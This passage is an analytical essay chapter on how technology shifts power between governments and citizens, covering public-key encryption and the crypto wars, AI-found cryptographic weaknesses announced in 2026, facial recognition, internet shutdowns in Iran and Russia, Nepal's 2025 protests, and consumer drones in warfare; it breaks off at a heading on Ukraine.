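With an ordinary cipher, both people need the same key, so they have to share it secretly beforehand. American academics published a way around this in 1976 and the first full system, RSA, in 1977. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Two strangers on a tapped line can therefore agree on a secret key for an ordinary cipher. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which show who wrote a message or issued a software update.

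RSA relies on multiplication being easier to do than to undo. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, and the gap grows quickly as the numbers get larger. The private key depends on two very large prime numbers, and the public key contains their product but not the primes themselves. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit product using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. A common RSA key has 617 digits. RSA keys are longer than those in the table because factoring methods are much faster than trying every key.

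Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. As The Record notes, the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to speed up some calculations, could factor numbers far faster than an ordinary one. Existing quantum computers are much too small to do this. The internet company Cloudflare wrote in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that 15 was the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating.

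An ordinary computer might also have a shortcut. Public-key encryption needs functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Cryptography* describes their existence as an open problem. A proof that they exist would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Each added bit doubles the work of a brute-force search as a matter of arithmetic, but confidence that no shortcut exists rests on decades of failed attempts to find one.

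In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that encrypting a message with a random key of the same length, used only once, makes it unbreakable no matter what computers the attacker has. The two people must exchange the key in advance, so the method is unworkable for strangers and for most everyday use. A mathematical breakthrough against methods that lack such a proof could therefore make secret communication much less convenient, but not impossible.

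### PGP, Bernstein and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, according to the news outlet SAN (2026). Companies could easily get permission to export software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

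Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and peace activist, released a free public-key encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. A Senate bill had just proposed that companies keep messages readable to the government, and he wanted people to have encryption before it could become law. Users soon copied PGP abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years as a possible arms exporter and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had by then published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

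Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the American constitution protects computer code as speech. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never finished the rehearing, SAN reports.

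In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Each call began with a block of data that investigators would need, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block's 16-bit checksum was correct.

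Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. Clipper encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, but the checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The call would then go through normally, but investigators would get nothing useful from the block.

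Blaze's discovery embarrassed the programme, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Few people wanted a telephone whose keys the government held when they could get PGP for free, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one.

### Why the government gave way

SAN credits the first Bernstein ruling with pushing President Clinton to move most commercial encryption, in November 1996, from the munitions list to a less restrictive one run by the Commerce Department. The spread of encryption abroad was probably a bigger reason. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners, and online shopping could not grow without such encryption. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining limits.

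Encryption made its users self-reliant in a way the Stinger missile did not, because no single supplier could have withdrawn PGP once people had copied it. The American government also had to listen to courts and exporters. A ruler who could ignore both might have resisted encryption for longer, with some harm to trade.

According to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA spent about $250 million a year on a programme that, among other things, tried to influence the design of commercial products so that the agency could get past their encryption.

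### Spyware, seized phones and contact records

Encryption protects a message between two devices, but spyware on the recipient's phone can copy the message once it is decrypted for reading. In 2016 the Israeli company NSO Group charged governments $500,000 to install its spyware system, $650,000 for the first ten phones and $800,000 for a hundred more, according to price documents that the *New York Times* obtained. At $8,000 a phone, the rate for the additional hundred, watching one in every thousand people in a country of 50 million would cost $400 million, and watching everyone would cost $400 billion. Spyware can therefore defeat encryption for chosen targets, but a government that had to pay such prices could not afford to use it on everyone.

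AI could change those prices by making it cheaper to find the flaws in phone software that spyware depends on. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that an Anthropic project with other technology companies found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks. Cheaper discovery helps spyware makers, but it also helps manufacturers repair the flaws first, except on phones that no longer receive updates.

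Police can also seize a phone. The FBI paid a contractor about $900,000 in 2016 to open a dead gunman's iPhone. In Britain, a suspect who refuses an order to hand over a password can go to prison for two years, or five in a national security case. These methods require the police to know whom to arrest.

In one operation the FBI secretly ran the encrypted service itself. Criminals bought more than 12,000 phones from a company called Anom without knowing that the FBI received a copy of every message, and they had no way of checking what the phones did. By June 2021 police had collected 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests.

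Most encrypted services also leave traces of who contacted whom and when, known as metadata. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Metadata is especially useful against an organisation. An informer who obtained an issue of the *Chronicle of Current Events* usually learned only one name, but the KGB could have used phone records to trace the whole chain of readers back to Moscow.

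Governments need encryption themselves, which limits how hard they fight it. FBI Director Christopher Wray once called strong encryption "an urgent public safety issue." But The Star's *US official fighting Chinese telecom intrusions urges more encryption* (2024) reports that an official leading the response to alleged Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies urged people to use encryption.

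### Legal demands on companies

A government can also order a company to keep messages readable. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's online backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even under a court order. Britain served Apple with a secret order, called a technical capability notice, that required it to retain access. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple responded by withdrawing the feature in Britain in February 2025.

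Britain's first demand would have reached users in other countries, and Britain withdrew it after objections from Washington, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. A revised notice covered only British users, and Apple challenged it in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had filed their own complaint in March 2025. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the argument that admitting this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

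In the European Union, the main dispute is over a law against child sexual abuse material that the European Commission proposed in 2022. The proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, which in practice means scanning them on the phone before encryption. The European Parliament decided in November 2023 that the law should exempt encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position, leaving them to negotiate a common text with Parliament. The Commission has also announced plans to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption tools from 2030.

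In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* that weakening encryption for every user to read the messages of a few was disproportionate. Russia had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt certain users' messages. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, so the ruling matters more to governments that still accept its jurisdiction. These include Britain's, since the court is separate from the EU.

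Apple's feature was easier to remove than PGP because one company controlled it. Most people use encryption supplied by large companies, which have offices and customers that a government can threaten. Even so, iMessage and FaceTime remained encrypted in Britain, and people could still install other encryption software.

### The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

All these methods leave the encryption itself intact. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the American government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods.

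VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says that the private discussions began in the summer and that Google had made similar but lesser progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger.

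On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other American agencies said in a joint statement the same day that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. The NSA said that adversaries were already storing messages for this purpose.

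The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this risk as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years before its sender switches to safer encryption, and z the number of years before an attacker can break the old kind. Messages sent just before the switch are in danger if

x + y > z

American agencies have about four years, until the end of 2030, to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If their messages must stay secret for ten years, an attack that becomes possible within the next fourteen years could do harm. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems in about half a year, in the first half of 2027.

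Dissidents face the same problem, and changing their encryption later does not protect messages that the police have already stored. Those messages may name people who are still in the country when the police learn to read them.

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic said their findings do not affect these standards.

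### Anthropic's separate lattice result

Five days before the joint announcement, Anthropic had published four papers that many people confused with the withheld findings. The papers cover a different subject, lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the new NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices with a special structure. An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems. The method is faster than previously known ones only with keys far larger than anyone uses, and it is slower at real key sizes.

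The attack is impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports it would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits. That number also has 302 digits, so one of the reports may have confused operations with bits, but neither quantity is close to achievable.

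The result still matters a little for the long term. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. The withheld findings are therefore a reason to move to the new standards quickly, but the lattice papers are a mild reason not to rely on those standards alone.

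The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers who examined the lattice papers, recommended going ahead with the move. It also encouraged systems whose owners can replace a broken scheme quickly, and hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. To defeat a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break every scheme in it.

### Private discoveries and public standards

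The withheld findings support the fear that AI will concentrate code-breaking in a few hands. For months, a few companies and governments knew about weaknesses unknown to ordinary users. Governments have kept such advantages secret for much longer. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that supplied encryption machines to more than 120 countries over the years, and rigged its machines so they could read the messages. The full story came out only in 2020. A ruler who wanted to read his citizens' messages would have good reason to keep secret a discovery like those of 2026.

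The American government warned the public instead, partly because its own secrets were at risk. The algorithms approved for American national security systems include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are also public standards that anyone can use for free (Stern, 2026). An agency that relies on a standard has a strong reason to want it to be secure. Once people adopt the new standards, a secret way to break the old ones gives no access to their new messages.

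Much of that change had happened before the warning. By October 2025, post-quantum encryption protected most of the human web traffic that reached Cloudflare, which handles connections for a large share of websites. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* puts the company's figure for December 2026 at 73 percent. Most of these users did nothing, because browser makers and website operators switched the protection on for them. The 73 percent figure does not cover stored files, digital signatures or traffic that never passes through Cloudflare.

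AI can also improve the standards. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had found a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme NIST was considering. ITWeb reports that the flaw cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, equivalent to taking 26 bits off a key. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that governments should not slow this research, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. If she is right, any lead in code-breaking will be temporary, but the knowledge will reach hostile governments as well as defenders.

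For new messages, switching to the new public standards seems to help defenders more than secret knowledge of the old weaknesses helps attackers. That depends on the discoverers choosing to warn people, and on the new standards withstanding attacks by the same AI models that exposed the old weaknesses. Outsiders without comparable models cannot easily check whether the new standards are that strong. The review group therefore asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them, as well as the attacks that worked.

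Some people will also get the remedy late. Coin Insider notes that the cryptography verifying a device's basic software can be difficult or impossible to replace after sale, so some owners will need new hardware. An intelligence agency can afford that more easily than a dissident with an old phone.

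## Evading automated surveillance and internet shutdowns

Many governments can now identify protesters with facial recognition and cut their phones' connections. Encryption can hide what protesters write to each other, but it prevents neither of these. Protesters have responded with fairly cheap countermeasures, such as masks, leaderless online coordination and smuggled satellite terminals. This contest bears more directly than a guerrilla war on whether a ruler can do without popular consent, because the government is confronting its own unarmed citizens.

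### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies, mainly the police, and facial-recognition firms. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

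Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. The places with the most of it are therefore also the ones prone to protest, so a simple comparison between places would mislead. Beraja and colleagues instead used rain and thunder, which affect whether people gather regardless of what police have bought. They identified the weather that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

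Let W be how favourable the weather is to unrest and A the amount of facial recognition the local police have bought, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Leaving out small terms, their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

One extra unit of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 units in a place with average purchases of the technology, but by only 0.69 where purchases are one standard deviation higher. The technology therefore weakened the effect of weather by a quarter, which doesn't mean it cut all unrest by a quarter. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect of weather fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

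With all the economic controls included, the estimated reduction is 28 percent, but the margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 54 percent. Police forces that bought facial recognition may also have changed in other ways that discouraged protest. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest. That makes good local government or a general enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out other changes in policing.

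The study also covers small local disputes more than challenges to the regime, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules despite the cameras. Surveillance did make taking part more dangerous. Police later questioned many participants, some of whom they had apparently traced through phone data. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks, although they were also failing to contain the virus and were damaging the economy.

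### Hong Kong in 2019

In June 2019, huge crowds in Hong Kong marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Many protesters wore masks and held up umbrellas, which made it harder for cameras to identify them. They organized through an online forum and large chat groups, so the police had no central leadership to arrest.

These methods helped the movement keep going for months, and the government conceded by withdrawing the bill that autumn. In November, pro-democracy candidates took control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils. The protesters did not get their other demands, which included an independent inquiry into the police and fully democratic elections.

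The government responded mostly through law and policing. It banned masks at protests in October 2019. Police eventually arrested more than 10,000 people, many of them on the street, where masks did not prevent arrest, and prosecuted almost 3,000. Between June and November 2019, they handled about 3,700 seized phones as evidence. It is unclear how much the police used facial recognition.

In June 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong with sentences of up to life in prison. Prosecutors used it against 47 activists and politicians over an unofficial primary election, and in 2024 a court sentenced 45 of them to between four and ten years. They had organised or stood in the primary under their own names, so anonymity could not have protected them. A movement needs publicly known people to contest elections, publish newspapers and negotiate, even if it can march without leaders.

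The pandemic also helped the authorities, who banned gatherings of more than four people in March 2020. Hong Kong's government had Beijing's backing, so it could withstand losing much of the city's support. The masks and umbrellas made surveillance less effective, but the state could suppress the movement without identifying everyone in the crowd.

### Surveillance and detention in Xinjiang

From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. A police system combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records to flag people as suspicious. According to leaked government documents, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to camps and arrested another 706.

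The software did not replace police officers. Xinjiang advertised about 90,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016, and its spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017. Officials also stayed in Uyghur homes to watch families. There has been little open resistance since then, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to the software, because the state was also locking up so many people. *AI-tocracy* does not settle this, partly because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. Beraja and colleagues report that Xinjiang's provincial government issued almost 40 percent of the region's police AI contracts.

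Protesters in Hong Kong could put on masks and then go home, but Uyghurs had to pass checkpoints and hand over their phones in daily life, so cheap countermeasures had little chance of working for them. China's surveillance campaign was very expensive, however, and was aimed mostly at a minority of about 12 million people in a country of 1.4 billion. The state would need far more police to treat the whole population this way.

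### Iran's shutdowns

A government can also stop protesters from communicating at all. Almost all of Iran's internet traffic with other countries passes through two gateways, and a state company owns the larger one. Officials can block the traffic there without each internet provider's help. This is far cheaper than Soviet radio jamming, which took thousands of transmitters, but it also cuts off the country's own businesses.

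Iran shut down the internet in January 2026 in response to nationwide protests over the economy. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the number of Iranian devices answering signals from abroad fell from about 935,000 to 19,000. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* reports that traffic fell to a fraction of a percent of its earlier level. At first the authorities also cut domestic internet services and many phone lines (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*). They shut down the internet again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February.

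| Shutdown | Length | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Near-total blackout, with differences between providers |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Mobile networks at night, roughly 100 hours in all |
| June 2025 | 1 to 2 weeks | International traffic down about 90% |
| January 2026 | 17 days | Devices visible from abroad down 98% |
| March to May 2026 | 86 days | Devices visible from abroad down about 99% |

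The monitoring group NetBlocks put the direct cost of the second shutdown at $37.35 million a day, or about $3.3 billion in total, Independent Persian reports. The daily cost is roughly 4 percent of Iran's daily economic output. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated a similar $30 million to $40 million and thought indirect losses were probably twice as high, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). These are rough estimates, and the war was damaging the economy at the same time.

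During the January protests, *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* argued that economic harm would limit how long the government could keep the country offline. The second shutdown suggests that this limit exists but takes a long time to reach. The National (2026) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian restored access in late May, over the objections of hardliners, after the blackout had destroyed businesses. Connections were still very slow in June and many services were still blocked, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026).

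Iran is also trying to reduce the economic damage that shutdowns do to it. It has built a domestic network that can keep banks, taxi apps and local messaging working when foreign connections are down. After the January blackout it allowed access only to an approved list of foreign services. In a trial at Tehran's Chamber of Commerce, people who wanted better access had to prove their identity in person and sign a promise not to misuse it. If this works, the government could keep most of the economy running while denying protesters a way to organise. But in November 2026 the official in charge of internet policy said the domestic network was still behind its targets, according to Report.az's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026).

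The shutdown was only part of the reason Iran's January protests failed. The government acknowledges more than 3,000 deaths, which it blames on terrorists, while foreign rights groups say security forces fired on protesters. Unconfirmed reports put the death toll in the tens of thousands. The blackout made it harder for Iranians to organise and to show the killings to the world, but fear of being shot could have kept people off the streets even without it.

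### Starlink terminals in Iran

Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, connects users directly to satellites and so bypasses Iran's internet gateways. Activists and smugglers had brought in about 50,000 terminals since 2022, roughly one for every 1,800 people. Owning one is punishable by up to two years in prison. Volunteers shared their connections, and Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that this gave thousands of people access in January. That was enough to get some videos and testimony out of the country, but far too little to coordinate a national movement.

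Iran began heavy jamming around 11 January. Aceto and colleagues report that up to 80 percent of the data was lost at times in some areas, while the service worked almost normally elsewhere. Euronews (2026) reports losses of up to 40 percent in parts of Tehran. Police also searched for terminals and raided sellers.

Iranian officials disagree about how well the state can control Starlink. In October, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, the head of internet policy, said that Iran had disabled Starlink terminals for the first time during the protests, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*. But Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, warned that Starlink could be the "final nail in the coffin" for state control of the internet. Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook* (2026) quotes him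 as saying that the government might have to cut off the electricity in the next crisis. Neither statement is strong evidence, because Aghamiri had reason to discourage buyers and Hakami may have wanted a change of policy. The measurements suggest that jamming made the service unreliable in places but didn't stop it.

Starlink, like the Stinger missile, does not make its users self-reliant, because one company can end the supply. In January, SpaceX made the service free for Iranians. In 2022, its owner, Elon Musk, reportedly ordered it switched off in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive. Ordinary phones that can connect to satellites would be much harder for police to find than a dish on a roof, but they would still depend on the companies that own the satellites.

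### Russia's mobile shutdowns

Russia's government began switching off mobile internet across much of the country in May 2025. It says the shutdowns are meant to hinder Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. The reason is plausible, but the monitoring project Na Svyazi found shutdowns in regions that had never declared a drone threat, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia breaks world record for imposed online blackouts in July* (2025).

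*Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025* (Goble, 2026) reports that Na Svyazi counted about 11,900 shutdowns that year. The campaign group Access Now recorded only 296 worldwide in 2024. The two counts are probably not comparable, because Na Svyazi seems to count each region separately on each day. Its July total of 2,099 is about 68 a day, and Russia has more than 80 regions.

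In March 2026 the shutdowns reached central Moscow and St Petersburg and lasted almost three weeks. They disrupted card payments, taxis and deliveries. Mobile networks carry 50 to 70 percent of Russia's data, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), but homes and offices with fixed lines stayed online. Muscovites bought paper maps, walkie-talkies and pagers, although The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (2026) notes that Russia no longer has a working pager service.

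The research group Top10VPN estimates that internet shutdowns and deliberate slowing cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, according to Radio Moldova's *The 16KB tactic*. That is about half a percent of the economy, which a government at war can evidently bear. The state is also pushing people towards Max, a messaging app it controls. *The Great Russian Firewall*, by the Polish research centre OSW, concludes that the Kremlin wants to stop discontented citizens from organising online, but that a complete blackout is still unlikely. There was no mass protest movement for the shutdowns to defeat, so their benefit to the government is harder to judge than their cost.

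### The fall of Nepal's government

On 4 September 2025, the government of Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, banned 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young Nepalis were already using them to mock the wealth of politicians' children. Activists called a protest for 8 September and coordinated it on Discord, one of the banned chat services. Police opened fire when protesters entered the parliament grounds, and 19 people died that day. The next day, crowds burned parliament and other government buildings, and Oli resigned.

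Mulmi (2025) recounts in *From Streets to Discord* that 7,586 people voted on Discord for an interim leader on 10 September and chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She took office two days later. In March 2026, voters brought the former rapper Balendra Shah to power as prime minister. By then the death toll was 76, including 51 people killed by gunfire.

Discord helped people gather quickly, but what the security forces did probably mattered more. Pokharel (2025), in *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister*, reports that police abandoned their posts on 9 September. The army chief and the other security chiefs agreed not to use force against the protesters and pressed Oli to resign. The army also hosted the talks that led to Karki's appointment, so the online vote alone did not put her in office.

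Oli's government was also unusually weak. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was 22.7 percent, and the same three parties had shared power for a decade amid repeated corruption scandals. *Why South Asia's Regimes Keep Falling* (Staniland, 2025) argues that loose, leaderless movements are powerful against governments whose parties have lost their legitimacy and organisation. Staniland calls success unusual and mentions similar protests in Indonesia and Kenya, where young people had the same apps but the governments survived.

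Nepal's ban was also far milder than Iran's shutdown, since it blocked certain platforms but left the internet running. A full shutdown might have slowed the protests, but it would not have made soldiers willing to fire on crowds. Iran's government survived because enough of its forces were willing to do so.

### AI and the staff needed for surveillance

Surveillance has traditionally needed many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Cameras and phones collect far more data than any such staff could look through, which is why much of it used to go unexamined.

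Language models could make it affordable for a government to read every message it can access. If each person in a country of 50 million wrote 2,000 words of accessible messages a day, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 830,000 people working eight hours a day. In 2025, several small commercial models could read a million tokens, or word fragments, for about ten cents. At that price, reading all the messages would cost about $5 million a year. Even a model fifty times as expensive would cost $250 million a year, far less than the wages of 830,000 readers.

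False alarms would add back some of the labour that automated surveillance saves. Suppose one person in a thousand is organising opposition in a country of 50 million, and the software flags 90 percent of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 45,000 organisers and 500,000 other people. If each case took an officer a day to check, about 2,200 officers would need a year to check them all. A careful government would still save a great deal of labour, and one willing to detain innocent people, as in Xinjiang, could skip most of the checking. Encryption would reduce what the software could read, but it would not protect public posts or ordinary phone calls.

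Governments are trying to use AI in this way. In 2025, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls and was building a language model trained on intercepted conversations. In October that year, OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools, including one to track Uyghurs' travel. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American defence department use its models for domestic mass surveillance, arguing that AI could combine scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life. These cases are evidence of government interest and of what developers think is possible, but they don't show how many analysts any government has been able to replace with AI.

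The best evidence on staffing comes from China's older facial-recognition systems. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Better software will probably take over much of the desk work. People still have to make arrests, guard prisoners and fire on crowds. In Nepal, the government fell within a day of its security chiefs deciding not to use force. A ruler whose AI only watches and analyses still depends on those people, although the AI could help him find out which of them are disloyal.

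## Drones made from consumer parts

Small drones give people a way to strike back, while masks and satellite terminals only help them get round a government's technology. Before the 2010s, few groups other than states could afford to watch an enemy from the air or strike one precisely from a distance. Parts from phones and hobby shops then made both affordable for insurgents and outnumbered armies. Their better-equipped opponents have since learned to stop most of the drones, and some now build the same drones in larger numbers.

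### How phones made drones cheap

A drone needs instruments to sense its tilt and position, so that it can fly steadily, and to send back pictures. These once came from aerospace suppliers and were expensive. Smartphones also need motion sensors, satellite-navigation receivers, cameras, radios and light batteries. Manufacturers made these parts by the hundred million, which cut the price of many of them to a few dollars. Chris Anderson, a magazine editor who co-founded a drone company, called the result "the peace dividend of the smartphone wars". Hobbyists wrote flight software and shared it for free.

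In 2013 DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone with four rotors, for $679. An American MQ-9 Reaper costs more than $20 million (Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*), about as much as 29,000 Phantoms. The Phantom flew for less than half an hour, but soldiers who only want to see over the next hill don't need the Reaper's heavy missiles or its ability to stay up for a day.

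Cheap electronics also lowered the price of one-way attack drones, which carry an explosive and destroy themselves when they strike. The smallest cost about $500, and a pilot steers them through a camera. The Iranian Shahed-136 is much larger and can carry a 40-kilogram warhead 2,000 kilometres. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) compares the Shahed's motor to a small motorcycle's.

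### Islamic State in Mosul

Islamic State, the jihadist group that once ruled much of Iraq and Syria, was the first armed group to make heavy use of consumer drones as weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center, at the American military academy, dates the group's first killing with a drone to October 2016, when a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers. In January 2017 the group released a video of nearly a dozen attacks from the air.

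In the last two months of 2016, Islamic State carried out about one drone attack a day, according to ECFR, a European think tank. It was defending the Iraqi city of Mosul against Iraqi troops and an American-led coalition that controlled the sky. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled a day when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance almost stopped. According to Defense News (2017), he said that the enemy had for a time held "tactical superiority" in the air beneath the coalition's aircraft, and that his side could respond only with small arms.

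A coalition official, by contrast, told reporters that the drones had no "strategic effect", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The official was describing the whole battle rather than the bad days Thomas described. Hennigan reports in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* that the drones killed or wounded dozens of Iraqis. By comparison, Iraqi forces suffered thousands of casualties in Mosul, which fell in July 2017.

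Islamic State bought its drones from ordinary sellers abroad, but once Iraqi troops had largely cut Mosul off, most of the drones it flew came from stockpiles. American aircraft also bombed the drone programme in eastern Syria. In September 2017, coalition-backed fighters reported seven drone sightings, down from more than 60 earlier in the year. The group was also losing territory and fighters, so the bombing probably explains only part of the drop.

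### Myanmar's resistance

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and soon faced armed resistance across much of the country. The army had jets and helicopters, while the resistance had no aircraft. Volunteers formed units equipped with Chinese drones made for photography and farming.

In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies attacked in northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. Drones helped it overrun scores of army posts within weeks. In August 2024 it captured the regional military headquarters at Lashio, the first that Myanmar's army had ever lost. The alliance also had artillery and thousands of experienced infantry, and China seems to have tolerated the offensive at first because it wanted to close criminal scam centres there. Drones achieved much less by themselves. The resistance sent about thirty against the capital, Naypyidaw, in April 2024, but they did little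 damage.

The army then copied its opponents by buying thousands of drones, largely from China, and setting up its own drone units. It also obtained better jammers and conscripted tens of thousands of men. China meanwhile closed border crossings, pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting and tightened its controls on drone exports, which made drones and parts scarcer for the resistance. China also brokered a deal that returned Lashio to the army in April 2025. That October the army retook the town of Kyaukme in about three weeks, far less time than the rebels had needed to capture it.

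Of the main drone cases, Myanmar comes closest to a population fighting its own ruler. The resistance still held large parts of the country at the end of 2025, but its lead in drones had lasted only about two years. A neighbouring power helped end that lead by supplying the military and pressuring the resistance.

### Ukraine and the raid on Russia's bombers

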